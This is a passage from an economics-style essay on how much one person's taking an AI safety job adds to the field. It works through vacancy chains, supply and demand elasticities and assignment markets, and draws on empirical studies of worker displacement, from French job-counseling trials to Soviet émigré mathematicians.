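| Jobs added by one newcomer | 5/25 = 0.2 | 15/20 = 0.75 |

The 0.2 is an average, since no employer creates a fifth of a job when pay drops by $60. Most newcomers don't change the number of jobs, but occasionally one leads an employer to hire an extra person. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan justifies this figure by arguing that if 1,000 more workers would lead to a certain number of jobs, one more worker leads to a thousandth of that number on average. This is reasonable for accountants, but less so for AI safety, where 1,000 more workers would have nearly doubled the field as McAleese counted it in 2025 and changed its funders, its salaries and the kind of work available.

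In Ruth's chain, the fraction is roughly the chance that the field creates a post for somebody at the end. If Omar would produce 24 in a new post, Ruth's net impact is 30.3 with a chance of 0.2 and 43.5 with a chance of 0.75.

But the person who leaves when pay falls may not be Omar. In this model, all the workers are equally skilled, and the ones who leave are those who can do nearly as well elsewhere. In AI safety, that could easily be an excellent engineer with an offer from an AI company, while someone with few alternatives stays. Ruth can't tell from the number of jobs added which of the two the field loses.

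### The 2014 estimates

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan didn't think one number could fit every kind of job, and offered these tentative estimates:

| Type of job | Jobs added per newcomer | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quota limits the number of places | Close to 0 | British barristers |
| Skills transfer easily to other industries | Less than 0.5 | Banking, consulting |
| Workers strongly prefer this kind of work | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Charities |
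| The employer hires everyone above a certain standard | Close to 1 | GiveWell, which recommends charities |

Todd gave a similar range, 0.2 to 0.8, for ordinary job markets in his comments on Kuhn's post.

These are educated guesses, and the existing measurements vary too widely to be very reassuring. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites one study that put the elasticity of the supply of nurses to an individual hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and another that put it at 0.1. If e_D were 1, a market with an e_S of 3.8 would gain about 0.2 jobs per newcomer, and one with an e_S of 0.1 would gain about 0.9, which covers most of the possible range.

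The estimate of 0.5 to 1 for charities may not apply to AI safety organizations. It assumes that workers are attached to the cause while employers respond readily to pay. But O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also expected effective altruist organizations to respond less to pay than other employers, because they need specialized people and can't easily hire anyone else instead. If e_D and e_S are both small, the fraction could be almost anything between 0 and 1. For example, elasticities of 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.2 if the employers' elasticity is the smaller one and 0.8 if it is the larger.

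Employers that hire everyone above a bar are also less of an exception than they seem. A commenter called Paul, presumably Christiano since he mentions his own post on replaceability, asked how such an employer sets its bar. If a trading firm hires anyone who will make it money, the bar should rise as more good traders enter the industry, because each of them then makes less. A new trader at the firm may therefore displace nobody this year but still cause it to turn somebody away later. The equivalent for an AI safety group would be a funder becoming choosier once the obvious projects have staff.

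### Pay and posts in AI safety

Most of the money for nonprofit safety work comes from grants. Suppose a group has $1.5 million a year for salaries, enough for ten researchers at $150,000. If pay fell by 1 percent, it could afford about 1 percent more researchers, so e_D would be about 1. A newcomer would then add 1/(1 + e_S) jobs, or half a job if e_S is also 1.

This happens only if the group cuts pay when more people apply. An employer with 670 applicants for one opening could presumably find someone who would do the job for less, but employers in this position seem to raise their standards instead. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan explains that when something such as a union agreement or a minimum wage keeps pay above the level at which everyone who wants a job has one, another applicant makes the queue longer without adding any jobs.

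Lower salaries wouldn't let organizations hire many more junior researchers, because senior researchers would have no more time to supervise them. The number of junior research jobs added is therefore probably close to zero in the short run.

For experienced people, it may be close to one. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told Business Insider in 2026 that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but was limited mainly by the supply of talent, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR then had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. A qualified person hired there probably displaces nobody. The formula doesn't cover someone who moves there from another safety group, because it counts only people new to the field as newcomers.

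The same shortage affects organizations that audit AI companies. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there aren't enough qualified people for the kind of regime that Massachusetts lawmakers have proposed, with yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Training more auditors may take longer than many people realize. In such a market, the law sets the number of audits, and higher pay can move auditors from one employer to another but can't quickly produce more of them.

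LinkedIn counted 91 percent more AI safety postings than a year earlier, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). Employers want more people than they did, perhaps because of new laws and more powerful models, but this isn't evidence that they created posts because more people applied, which is what e_D measures. LinkedIn's definition is also broad, and the well-paid jobs InternetUA lists include child safety policy at Google and Anthropic.

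AI safety also has few employers, and a newcomer seems to add fewer jobs in such a market than in a competitive one, at least if the supply curve is a straight line. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought a newcomer would add slightly more, which looks like a mistake. An employer that dominates its market has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person, so the cost of an extra hire rises twice as fast as pay. A newcomer therefore moves the supply curve one worker to the right but the cost curve only half a worker. If the supply and demand curves are equally steep, the newcomer adds half a job in a competitive market and a third of a job when there is a single employer.

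### Comparing the best possible totals

Elasticities suit large markets, where one person makes a tiny difference. Small markets have an exact counterpart to step 5, which doesn't need pay to move by $60 at a time. Shapley and Shubik (1971), in *The assignment game I*, imagined a housing market in which each seller has one house and each buyer wants one. If a buyer values a house at $26,000 and its owner values it at $18,000, a sale gains them $8,000 in total, and the price only determines how they split it. They proved that there are always prices at which buyers, each looking for their own best deal, end up paired with sellers in the way that makes the total gain across the market as large as possible (if two buyers like the same house equally, somebody may have to break the tie).

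People and posts can take the place of buyers and houses. Let V be the largest total output that any assignment of people to posts can achieve. Then

Ruth's marginal contribution = V(with Ruth) − V(without Ruth).

If hiring always leads to the best assignment, this is also her net impact. The best assignment of the four people in Ruth's chain produces 218.5, and the best assignment of the other three without her produces 193. The difference is 25.5, the same as the sum over the links, and calculating it doesn't require knowing that Karl went to the university.

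Shapley and Shubik also discuss a market with eight sellers and ten buyers of identical horses. The five buyers who value a horse most each get one, for a total gain of $57. If the fifth of them, who values a horse at $22, leaves the market, a buyer who values one at $21 takes their place and the total falls by $1. If the highest-valuing buyer leaves instead, who values a horse at $30, the same $21 buyer gets a horse and the total falls by $9. Because the horses are identical, it doesn't matter how many people switch horses in between. The replacement view is exact here for the same reason it was exact when all the posts were equally important.

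In such a market, people could even tell their net impact from their pay. Núñez and Rafels, in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*, credit the economists Demange (1982) and Leonard (1983, *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions*) with independently proving that the most anyone can earn is exactly their marginal contribution. If someone asked for more, others could make a better deal without them.

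In Ruth's case, suppose employers value each unit of output at one unit of pay, with pay measured as the amount above what Omar could earn elsewhere.

- Omar would do the think tank job for nothing extra and produce 30. Lena would produce 42.5, so she can ask for at most 12.5.
- The university could hire Lena for 12.5 and keep 68 − 12.5 = 55.5. Karl would produce 76, so he can ask for at most 20.5.
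- The nonprofit could hire Karl for 20.5 and keep 95 − 20.5 = 74.5. Ruth would produce 100, so she can ask for at most 25.5.

From Omar up to Ruth, pay rises by 12.5, then 8, then 5. These increases equal the gains from the three links in Ruth's chain. Her highest possible pay therefore already includes everything that happens further down the chain, and she could learn her net impact from a good salary negotiation without knowing about Lena.

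### When employers don't reach the best arrangement

The shortcut fails if employers don't put people where they produce the most. In two earlier versions of Ruth's chain, Karl was unusually good or unusually bad at the university's theoretical work, but each employer still hired whoever it preferred. The table compares Ruth's marginal contribution under the best assignments with her actual net impact.

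| Karl's ability at the university | Best total with Ruth | Best total without her | Marginal contribution | Actual net impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 | 218.5 | 193 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 150 | 262.5 | 235 | 27.5 | 69.5 |
| 70 | 217.5 | 193 | 24.5 | 5.5 |

When Karl's ability at the university is 150, he should work there whether or not Ruth applies, with Lena at the nonprofit if Ruth doesn't. The shortcut assumes he does work there. Without Ruth, however, the nonprofit would have hired him, and 42 of Ruth's 69.5 points come from accidentally correcting that mistake. When Karl's ability at the university is 70, Ruth's arrival causes a mistake, because the best assignment would put her at the university and leave him at the nonprofit. The three marginal contributions are all between 24.5 and 27.5, but the actual effects differ by a factor of more than twelve.

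In Shapley and Shubik's market, pay would prevent both mistakes. Without Ruth, the university would produce 52 more with Karl, who is gifted at theory, than with Lena, while the nonprofit would produce only 10 more with him than with her. The university would therefore outbid the nonprofit. A real professor with a fixed grant and a university pay scale probably couldn't, even if Karl's work there was worth far more to the world. METR can offer $503,000 because its donors will pay for it, and OpenAI can offer up to $325,000 for a data scientist in safety because it has customers and investors. Neither salary is much evidence of how the same person's work would compare at a small university group.

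The university also has to know how good Karl is. Employers told MATS Research that they learn more from having worked with someone, or from a trusted colleague's strong recommendation, than from interviews or even publications. Relying on these may be the best way to avoid bad hires, but it gives an advantage to people who already know the right colleagues. Much senior hiring also happens without an advertisement, according to *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, so Karl may not hear about the job that would suit him better.

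If pay can't adjust, a post may stay empty while someone is out of work, even when a different assignment would fill every post. *Note on the size of a stable matching* (Gutin, Neary and Yeo, 2025) gives an example with two workers and two employers. To apply it to AI safety, suppose a senior researcher would work at either an AI company or a small nonprofit but prefers the company, while a junior researcher would work only at the company. The company would take either of them but prefers the senior one, and the nonprofit can use only someone senior. The company then hires the senior researcher, the nonprofit's post stays empty, and the junior researcher has no job. Both posts could have been filled if the senior researcher had gone to the nonprofit and the junior one to the company.

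If another senior researcher now arrives and takes the nonprofit job, the number of filled posts rises from one to two. The shortcut would count this person as adding no filled posts, because both could have been filled without them. It would have been right if the nonprofit could have paid the first senior researcher enough to join.

Gutin and colleagues prove that the market always fills at least half as many posts as the arrangement that fills the most. In every pair in that fuller arrangement, at least one of the two must also have a partner in the market's arrangement, because otherwise both would be free and would choose each other. Each pair the market forms has only two members, so it can account for at most two pairs in the fuller arrangement, which therefore has at most twice as many pairs. This is a theoretical limit, not an estimate for AI safety, but it fits a field where employers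 complain of shortages while hundreds of people apply for a single job.

### Which of Christiano's premises hold

It is safe to assume that somebody else would do most junior research jobs if an applicant didn't, but this is a poor assumption for auditors, experienced supervisors and the senior staff METR is looking for. Pay and the number of posts respond to the supply of workers over the years, as funders start new programs and people found new groups, but an individual applicant mostly faces posts and salaries that employers have already set.

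The assumption that many small effects average out is also doubtful. The field has about a hundred employers, and someone with an unusual specialty may have only three or four to choose from, so a hiring freeze at one of them would remove a quarter or a third of that person's options. The assumption of an efficient market fits AI safety least well, because employers know little about most candidates and researchers' pay depends on who has money.

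Christiano's sixth step is more plausible than the others, because many people in AI safety do accept less pay for the sake of the cause. If Ruth takes $60,000 less than she could earn elsewhere and a researcher costs $150,000, her employer saves two-fifths of the cost of another researcher. That saving is worth a lot to a group that is short of money and very little to METR, which could raise more and still not find people to hire.

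Some people won't move for any salary. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) writes as one of a group who turned down jobs at AI companies, and worries that these companies are drawing away the professors and students society needs to govern what they build. If Karl feels the same way, a better offer from an AI company won't persuade him to leave the university, however much more good he might do at the company. Christiano recognized that his analysis doesn't hold for people whose values are so unusual that they take jobs nobody else would consider, unless they can somehow trade with people who have different values.

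The market argument is much more useful for the job Ruth gives up than for the one at the nonprofit, where she still has to ask about Karl. If she was a software engineer at an ordinary company, thousands of employers and hundreds of thousands of engineers will adjust to her leaving, and her pay is a reasonable guide to what the economy loses. She can count the loss as one engineer at the margin, plus whatever she would have donated, without asking who replaced her.

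## What studies of displaced workers have found

Nobody has followed the runners-up for AI safety jobs, but economists have studied people who lost out to other workers elsewhere. Some studies look at government programs that help people into work, because governments spend heavily on them and want to know how many participants took jobs from others. Other studies look at political upheavals that sent a group of experts into a profession that wasn't expecting them, which resembles Ruth joining AI safety as a newcomer, but on a larger scale.

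### From gross jobs to net jobs

Evaluators use the word additionality for the part of a result that wouldn't have happened without the action they are judging. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) explained to British officials how to estimate it for housing and business projects. The government has since withdrawn the guide as no longer current, but its method is a good example of how such estimates work. An official starts with the gross number of jobs at the businesses a project supports and makes up to four deductions:

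- Deadweight is whatever would have happened anyway, such as jobs that a company was about to create without any help.
- Leakage is the share of the benefits that goes to people outside the target group, as when commuters take jobs meant for local residents.
- Displacement is the loss of activity elsewhere in the target area, for example because a supported business takes customers or skilled workers from a competitor.
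- Substitution is displacement inside a single firm, which might hire a jobless person to get a subsidy and let another employee go.

The official then adds a multiplier for the further jobs that depend on the new workers' spending and the firms' local purchases. In one of the guide's examples, a business support project is expected to create 500 jobs, while the same businesses would create 80 without it.

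| | With the project | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross jobs | 500 | 80 |
| After 10% leakage | 450 | 72 |
| After 50% displacement | 225 | 36 |
| After a multiplier of 1.15 | 259 | 41 |

The column on the right is the deadweight, so the project adds 259 − 41 = 218 jobs. The example makes no deduction for substitution. The displacement figure matters most here, and it is a rough judgment. Officials without local data could choose 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The project would add 326 jobs with 25 percent displacement and 109 with 75 percent.

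The figure also depends on how broadly the evaluator measures displacement. City Challenge was a British program to revive run-down urban areas. According to an evaluation that the Homes and Communities Agency cites, 8 percent of the jobs from City Challenge's training projects displaced other jobs within the target area, 31 percent within the wider district, and 80 percent within the whole country. Similarly, an AI safety group that considers only its own staff will see much less displacement than a funder that considers the whole field.

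These deductions usually stop at the first person displaced. If a supported firm's growth forces a competitor to lay off a welder, the official subtracts the welder's job but doesn't ask where the welder went. The guide mentions that a project can have further benefits by "freeing up" jobs for the target group. It also says officials could allow for people moving away or leaving the workforce when estimating displacement, but often haven't.

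Suppose a training program reports that 20 of its graduates found AI safety jobs. Eight would have found one anyway, and nine of the other twelve took posts that someone else would have had. If the nine people they displaced left the field, the program added three people to it. If four of those displaced people instead filled posts that would otherwise have stayed empty, the program added seven. If those four took posts from others, who then left the field, the program again added three. The number added depends only on whether each chain ends with someone leaving the field or filling a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

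A count of jobs is a poor measure of what Ruth does for AI safety, though. All three posts in her chain are filled whether or not she joins, so her joining adds nothing to the count. Her net impact is still 25.5, because each post has a better person in it if she joins. The studies of job programs below have the same limitation, since they measure whether people found work and not how well they did it.

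### The French trial

A simple trial of a job program offers help to randomly chosen job seekers and compares them with the rest. If the people who get help take jobs from the people who don't, the comparison is misleading, because the gap between the groups grows even though no more people have jobs.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, avoided this problem by randomizing twice. They worked with the French government on a counseling program for young people who had at least a two-year degree and had been out of stable work for six months or more. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered counseling (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), then randomly chose who would get the offer within each area. This let them compare people without an offer to similar people in areas where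 nobody had one.

Private agencies did the counseling and gave each job seeker a personal caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable vacancies. An agency received 25 percent of its fee when someone enrolled, 40 percent if they found a job lasting at least six months, and the remaining 35 percent if they were still employed six months later. Otherwise, participants got much the same help with résumés and interviews as the public employment service offered.

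Many people on the official lists already had jobs, so the main results cover the 11,806 respondents who hadn't reported having one at the start. After eight months, those offered counseling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same area who weren't offered it. But those who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas without the program. People offered counseling were therefore only 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the program, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

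The 0.4 is an average of gains and losses. About 43 percent of the unemployed people with an offer enrolled, and they gained about 3.6 points. The other 57 percent got no extra help but still had to compete with the people who did. If they lost the same 2.1 points as people without an offer, the average is about 0.4.

Crépon and colleagues also calculated the effects per 1,000 people who enrolled. By the simple comparison, 57 of them had a long-term job after eight months because of the program. Compared with areas that had no program, the number was 36. The areas with the program had about 2,300 untreated people for every 1,000 participants, and about 48 of these missed out on a long-term job, leaving a net loss of 12 jobs. The estimates are also compatible with no effect, so they don't show that the program destroyed jobs. But the net result changes the case for funding the program. By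 the simple comparison, an extra €100,000 spent on counseling would have put 9.7 more people in work.

The evidence of displacement is weaker than these numbers suggest. The loss of 2.1 points is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and it appears among men but not women, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't explain. If displacement caused the loss, untreated people should have done worse where a larger share of job seekers had an offer, but the researchers couldn't show that they did. One explanation is that the eligible graduates were only about 19 percent of young job seekers, so raising the share of these graduates with an offer from 25 to 75 percent added fewer than 10 offers for every 100 young job seekers in the area.

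The trial may also have missed some displaced workers. If a graduate took a job that would have gone to someone with less education, the survey didn't include the person who lost out. Consistent with this, losses in fixed-term jobs were about three times as large in occupations where most of the competition came from other graduates.

Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials of social policies, reports in its 2013 summary that untreated people were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work in the most competitive markets, which were areas with high unemployment surveyed after the 2008 recession began. The researchers found no significant displacement elsewhere. The gains had disappeared after 12 months, when people with an offer were no more likely to have a long-term job than their neighbors, so the program mostly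 changed who found work first.

AI safety has both kinds of market, since its junior openings are crowded and its senior posts are hard to fill. The French results give some reason to expect heavy displacement among junior candidates and little among senior ones, although we can't estimate how much from them.

But counseling helped people search for jobs and wasn't meant to make them better at those jobs, as a research fellowship is. A fellowship that makes its graduates much better researchers benefits the field even if each of them takes a post that someone else would have filled.

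### Job search trials in Sweden and Denmark

Later trials have mostly found displacement too. In *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025) used the same two-step design in Sweden. The assistance reduced unemployment among recipients but also displaced others. It worked mainly because caseworkers told job seekers about specific vacancies, which led them to apply to the most relevant ones earlier. Whether the program was worthwhile overall depended on where in the labor market the displacement occurred and how much firms responded, presumably by creating more jobs.

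*Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, by Gautier, Muller and colleagues, examines a Danish program for unemployed workers that an earlier experiment had tested in certain regions. After the program started, nonparticipants in those regions found jobs more slowly than people elsewhere. Using a model of the labor market, the researchers estimated that adopting the program nationwide would leave people worse off overall. A standard cost-benefit analysis, which ignores nonparticipants, would have recommended it.

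A larger Danish experiment suggests that online job search advice can become less effective when more people receive it. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, the researchers gave unemployed people an online dashboard that showed them vacancies and suggested other occupations. The experiment covered about 92,000 people, and the share with access to the advice varied by region. Where fewer than half of job seekers had access, working hours and earnings rose by 8.5 to 9.5 percent over the next year for those who had it. The researchers write in their summary that when everyone gets such advice, more people compete for the same vacancies, which can undo the benefit.

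AI safety career advice may already have this problem. An adviser who tells one promising person about an obscure opening helps that person and may also help the employer. If several advisers and a popular job board send everyone to the same opening, the employer gets more applicants but may hire the person it would have hired anyway. Telling people about little-known jobs, or encouraging employers to create new ones, should cause less displacement.

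Not every study finds displacement. Crépon and colleagues cite an evaluation by Blundell and others of the New Deal, a British program for unemployed young people, which found no significant effect on ineligible people in the same areas. They also cite Amanda Pallais, who gave workers on an online job marketplace a short job and found little sign that this hurt others. They argue that some of the earlier studies didn't randomize how many people got help in each market, so areas with more participants may have differed in other ways. The online result may also be right for that market, where an extra worker competes with a huge number of people and employers can easily post another small task, but a field with a hundred employers is quite different.

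### Soviet mathematicians in America

None of these programs tried to bring new people into a research field, but the end of the Soviet Union had that effect. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran measured what happened to the roughly 29,000 mathematicians already there.

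The newcomers added only about 1 percent to the number of mathematicians, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about 7 for the Americans. They were also concentrated in certain areas. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in near isolation from each other for decades. The Soviets did far more work on differential and integral equations, for example, while the Americans did more statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose earlier work resembled Soviet mathematics with those whose work didn't.

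Americans whose earlier fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published about 2.2 fewer papers over the 17 years than those whose fields were unrelated to it. That is about a third of what the average American published. They also wrote fewer highly cited papers, except for the small group who coauthored papers with the émigrés, whose output of such papers did not rise.

Young mathematicians, most of whom probably didn't have tenure, suffered most of the harm. Among people with less than ten years of experience, having research fields that perfectly matched those of Soviet mathematicians roughly tripled the rate at which they stopped publishing. Young mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to move to another institution if their university hired an émigré, while older ones were no more likely to move. Some displaced mathematicians left academia, for example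 to work in finance.

Those who moved from a university that hired an émigré tended to end up at a much less prominent one. Borjas and Doran calculate that their new institutions had published 91 percent fewer papers, but that figure probably overstates the émigrés' effect. It doesn't account for how prominent each person's old university was, and almost any move from a top department is to a less prominent one. Some universities may also have hired an émigré because a young American had already failed to get tenure.

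To see whether the country gained overall, Borjas and Doran predicted how much each American mathematician would have published from 1992 to 1999 if nothing had changed, based on earlier publication records.

| Papers per year | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Americans whose work was most like Soviet mathematics | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| All other Americans | 4,420 | 4,860 |
| Soviet émigrés | 0 | 371 |
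| Total (rounded) | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The Americans published about 600 fewer papers a year than predicted, and the émigrés made up for 371 of them. A second method, which covers the years to 2008, puts the total 284 papers a year above the prediction. Neither difference in the total is statistically significant, so it probably didn't change much.

When the émigrés arrived, other mathematicians besides the weakest researchers moved down too. They got jobs with more teaching and fewer research contacts, and published less, much as Karl and Lena produce less once Ruth joins. The replacement view leaves out these losses. On that view, the total should have increased, because each émigré was far better than the weakest mathematician with a research job.

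The number of research jobs hardly changed when so many talented Soviet mathematicians arrived. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time faculty with doctorates at mathematics departments that grant PhDs increased only from 6,008 to 6,147. At the leading departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help the newcomers settle in, and all of them declined.

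AI safety differs most from mathematics in this respect. Its technical staff have been growing by about 21 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent over four years in those mathematics departments. A world-class researcher who wanted to join would probably not have to apply to 54 foundations for funding. Displacement by senior people should therefore be much weaker and shorter than it was in mathematics. But junior researchers may be in a position closer to the young Americans', because supervisors are scarce.

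Senior newcomers could make room for more people by supervising them, but the evidence on students is mixed. Students of the Soviet émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only about 3 percent of students had an émigré adviser. Students whose American advisers did Soviet-style mathematics published less than before, and Borjas and Doran estimate that the overall effect on students was slightly negative.

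Using papers to measure the total also has two problems. First, journals have limited space, so if the émigrés' papers replaced others that were nearly as good, the total would have stayed about the same however much mathematics people did. Citations to the combined work of Americans and émigrés were slightly higher than predicted, but again not significantly. Second, someone who left for Wall Street counts as producing nothing, although their work there may have had considerable value. AI safety researchers can publish online without waiting for journal space, but their readers' time is still limited.

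Competition for readers and journal space can displace people even if nobody takes their job. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés settled, but also where mathematicians shared more of their journals with the rest of the world. If Ruth writes the paper that Karl was planning to write, he has lost something whether or not she has his job, and adding up changes in posts would not count that loss.

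### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

An earlier group of refugees had nearly the opposite effect. After the Nazis began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933, many, including some chemists, moved to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared patents by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting in the émigrés' fields rose by 31 percent.

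The increase came from new American inventors whom the émigrés attracted to these fields, not from existing inventors becoming more productive. A study that followed only the established inventors would therefore have missed the main benefit. Borjas and Doran included the students who came later in their study, but their totals cover only the émigrés and the Americans who were active before the Soviet Union collapsed.

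The chemists enlarged their fields and the mathematicians didn't, most likely because there was room for more inventors. A chemical company that expects to make money from a new process can hire people to develop it, and there is no fixed number of patents. A mathematics department has to wait for a professor to leave or for the university to pay for another post.

The two results are also a little closer than they seem. The 31 percent is a comparison between fields, not an estimate of how much more Americans invented in total. If some of the new inventors would otherwise have worked on other problems in chemistry, those areas lost inventors to the émigrés' fields, and the net gain for the country would be smaller.

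AI safety lies between the two. A researcher who shows that a new approach works can attract people who would otherwise not have worked on safety, as the chemists did, and Ruth's net impact could then be far larger than the sum over her chain. But safety research seldom makes money for the people who do it, so outside the AI companies somebody has to persuade a donor to pay for each new post. And if the new approach mainly attracts people who already do other safety research, they have only moved within the field. For an ordinary junior hire, attracting new people is probably a small part of the effect.

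### Tracing whole chains through address records

All of these studies compare groups, and none shows who displaced whom. Vacancy chains can be traced link by link if the records are good enough. Gianelle and Tattara traced job vacancies with Italian employment records, and the economist Evan Mast traced housing vacancies in *The Effect of New Market-Rate Housing Construction on the Low-Income Housing Market* (2023).

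Mast studied whether expensive new apartments help people who can't afford them. He used address histories to identify 52,000 residents of new buildings in large American cities and find their previous homes. He then traced who had moved into those homes and where they had come from, continuing for six rounds. By the sixth round, nearly 40 percent of the homes were in neighborhoods with below-median incomes.

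That alone doesn't show how many of the moves happened because of the new buildings. Some people would have moved anyway, and some chains stop early because a home stays empty or the person who moves in doesn't vacate one, as when someone moves out of their parents' house. Although Mast had tens of thousands of address histories, he still needed a simulation with a range of assumptions to account for this. He estimated that a new building for 100 people eventually leads 45 to 70 people to leave neighborhoods with below-median incomes, mostly within three years.

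AI safety is small enough that somebody could collect similar records by hand, since most job changes would be visible on websites and LinkedIn profiles. It would be harder to tell who replaced whom. An apartment is the same apartment after the tenant leaves, but a growing organization that loses an evaluations researcher may hire two engineers and give the rest of the work to a manager. Somebody would have to ask the employer which of these hires, if any, it made because the researcher left.

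Three years is also a long time in a field that grows by a fifth every year. By the time a chain reached its fourth or fifth employer, new funding might have created posts for everyone in it, or a funder might have closed the next employer in the chain. Even complete job records would show only the vacancy chain that began at Ruth's old employer, not the displacement chain that began with Karl.

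## Estimating the effect of one particular hire

Someone deciding about a hire this month can't wait for records of whole chains, but they can still make a rough estimate. It has to start with who is making the decision. An applicant with an offer, an employer choosing between finalists and a funder considering whether to pay for the post need different calculations, even for the same job, because each can change something different.

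Ruth, a newcomer with an offer from the nonprofit, can change only where she works. The post exists whether or not she accepts, so she compares what the field produces if she accepts, 218.5, with what it produces if she declines, 193. The effect of her accepting is the difference, again 25.5, minus whatever good she would have done otherwise.

The funder can change whether the post exists. Suppose Ruth never applies. Before the nonprofit gets its money, Karl works at the university, Lena works at the think tank and Omar is outside the field. Together they produce 76 + 42.5 = 118.5. If the funder pays for the post, Karl takes it, Lena takes his job and Omar takes hers, and the total rises to 193. Funding the post adds 74.5, which the funder can compare with what the same money would do elsewhere.

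It would be a mistake to use Ruth's number for the funder's decision, because when good people compete for too few posts, each extra post matters more even though each applicant matters less. The fact that junior researchers are easy to replace is therefore closer to a reason for funding junior posts than a reason against it. If Ruth is available too, the nonprofit's post adds 91 instead of 74.5. Without the post, she would take the university job and push Karl down to the think tank, for a total of only 127.5.

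An employer filling an existing post can change only who gets it. Its estimate of a hire's effect has to include what the other finalist does instead and, if the new hire comes from another safety group, what happens to the job that person leaves.

### Hiring from another safety employer

The funder's 74.5 is the sum of three moves in a short vacancy chain:

| Who moves | Output before | Output after | Gain | Running total |
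| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karl, from the university to the nonprofit | 76 | 95 | 19 | 19 |
| Lena, from the think tank to the university | 42.5 | 68 | 25.5 | 44.5 |
| Omar, from outside the field to the think tank | 0 | 30 | 30 | 74.5 |

If the chain stops early, the post adds the running total at that point. If the think tank never replaces Lena, the gain is 44.5. If the university never replaces Karl, the gain is 19, even though the nonprofit has a new researcher producing 95. The gain is then Karl's ability times the difference in importance between his new post and his old one, so it would be negative if the old post were more important.

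These totals leave out Omar's outside value. If he would have donated enough to be worth 3, the full chain adds 71.5. If he would have done the work that speeds up dangerous AI, which counted as −15 earlier, the full chain adds 89.5.

The nonprofit could also have hired Omar directly. He would produce 60 there, and Karl and Lena would stay where they were. Hiring Karl is therefore better for the field if both openings get filled and worse otherwise. If each opening has the same probability q of being filled, the expected gain from hiring Karl is 19 + 25.5q + 30q², which exceeds 60 only when q is above about 82 percent.

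The gain also depends on how long each job stays vacant. If the outputs are per year, the university takes six months to replace Karl, and the think tank then takes four months to replace Lena, the field gains at a rate of 19 a year for the first six months, 44.5 for the next four and 74.5 for the last two. The total for the first year is about 37, half the gain shown in the table. If everyone then stays for two more years, the average over the three years is about 62 a year, only slightly better than hiring Omar and leaving everyone else in their current jobs.

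Asking Karl to stay at the university until it finds someone wouldn't help much. One of the two posts would be empty in the meantime either way, and it's better to leave the less important one empty. A few weeks' notice for a handover could help, though, because Lena may then need less time to learn the job.

So far the nonprofit has had no close second choice. Suppose its finalists are Karl, who still works at the university, and Ines, a newcomer with an ability of 90.

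| The nonprofit hires | What happens next | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | Karl and Lena stay where they are | 208.5 |
| Karl | Ines gets his old university job | 209.5 |
| Karl | Lena and Omar move up, and Ines leaves the field | 193 |
| Karl | The university post stays empty, and Ines leaves the field | 137.5 |

The nonprofit's own output is 5 higher with Karl in every case. For the field, hiring him is better by 1 at most, and worse by 15.5 or 71 if Ines gives up. In the third row, Karl would have to produce 110.5 at the nonprofit, about 23 percent more than Ines, to make up the difference.

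Employers still have a decent reason to prefer Karl, because they can see what he has already done in the field, while a newcomer might turn out much worse than her work test suggested. But a nonprofit that hires him can email the university about Ines. If the email gets her the job, it adds 16.5 points compared with the third row and 72 compared with the fourth, both well above the 5 points that decided the hire.

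### What happened after some real moves

80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (Todd, 2016) describes a small real chain from the organization's own hiring. It was looking for a researcher, and several candidates didn't join because they worried about being replaceable. Rob Wiblin took the job, and Todd thought he was probably better than the people 80,000 Hours would have hired otherwise. Judged by that comparison alone, the candidates were right to stay away, since the organization probably ended up with a better researcher.

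But Wiblin had been executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague moved half of his time from the Global Priorities Project to that role, and the Project then had to spend time looking for its own executive director. If one of the worried candidates had joined instead, neither organization would have had a disruptive change of leadership. The case also doesn't fit neatly into the table above, because a post that gets half of one person's time is only partly refilled.

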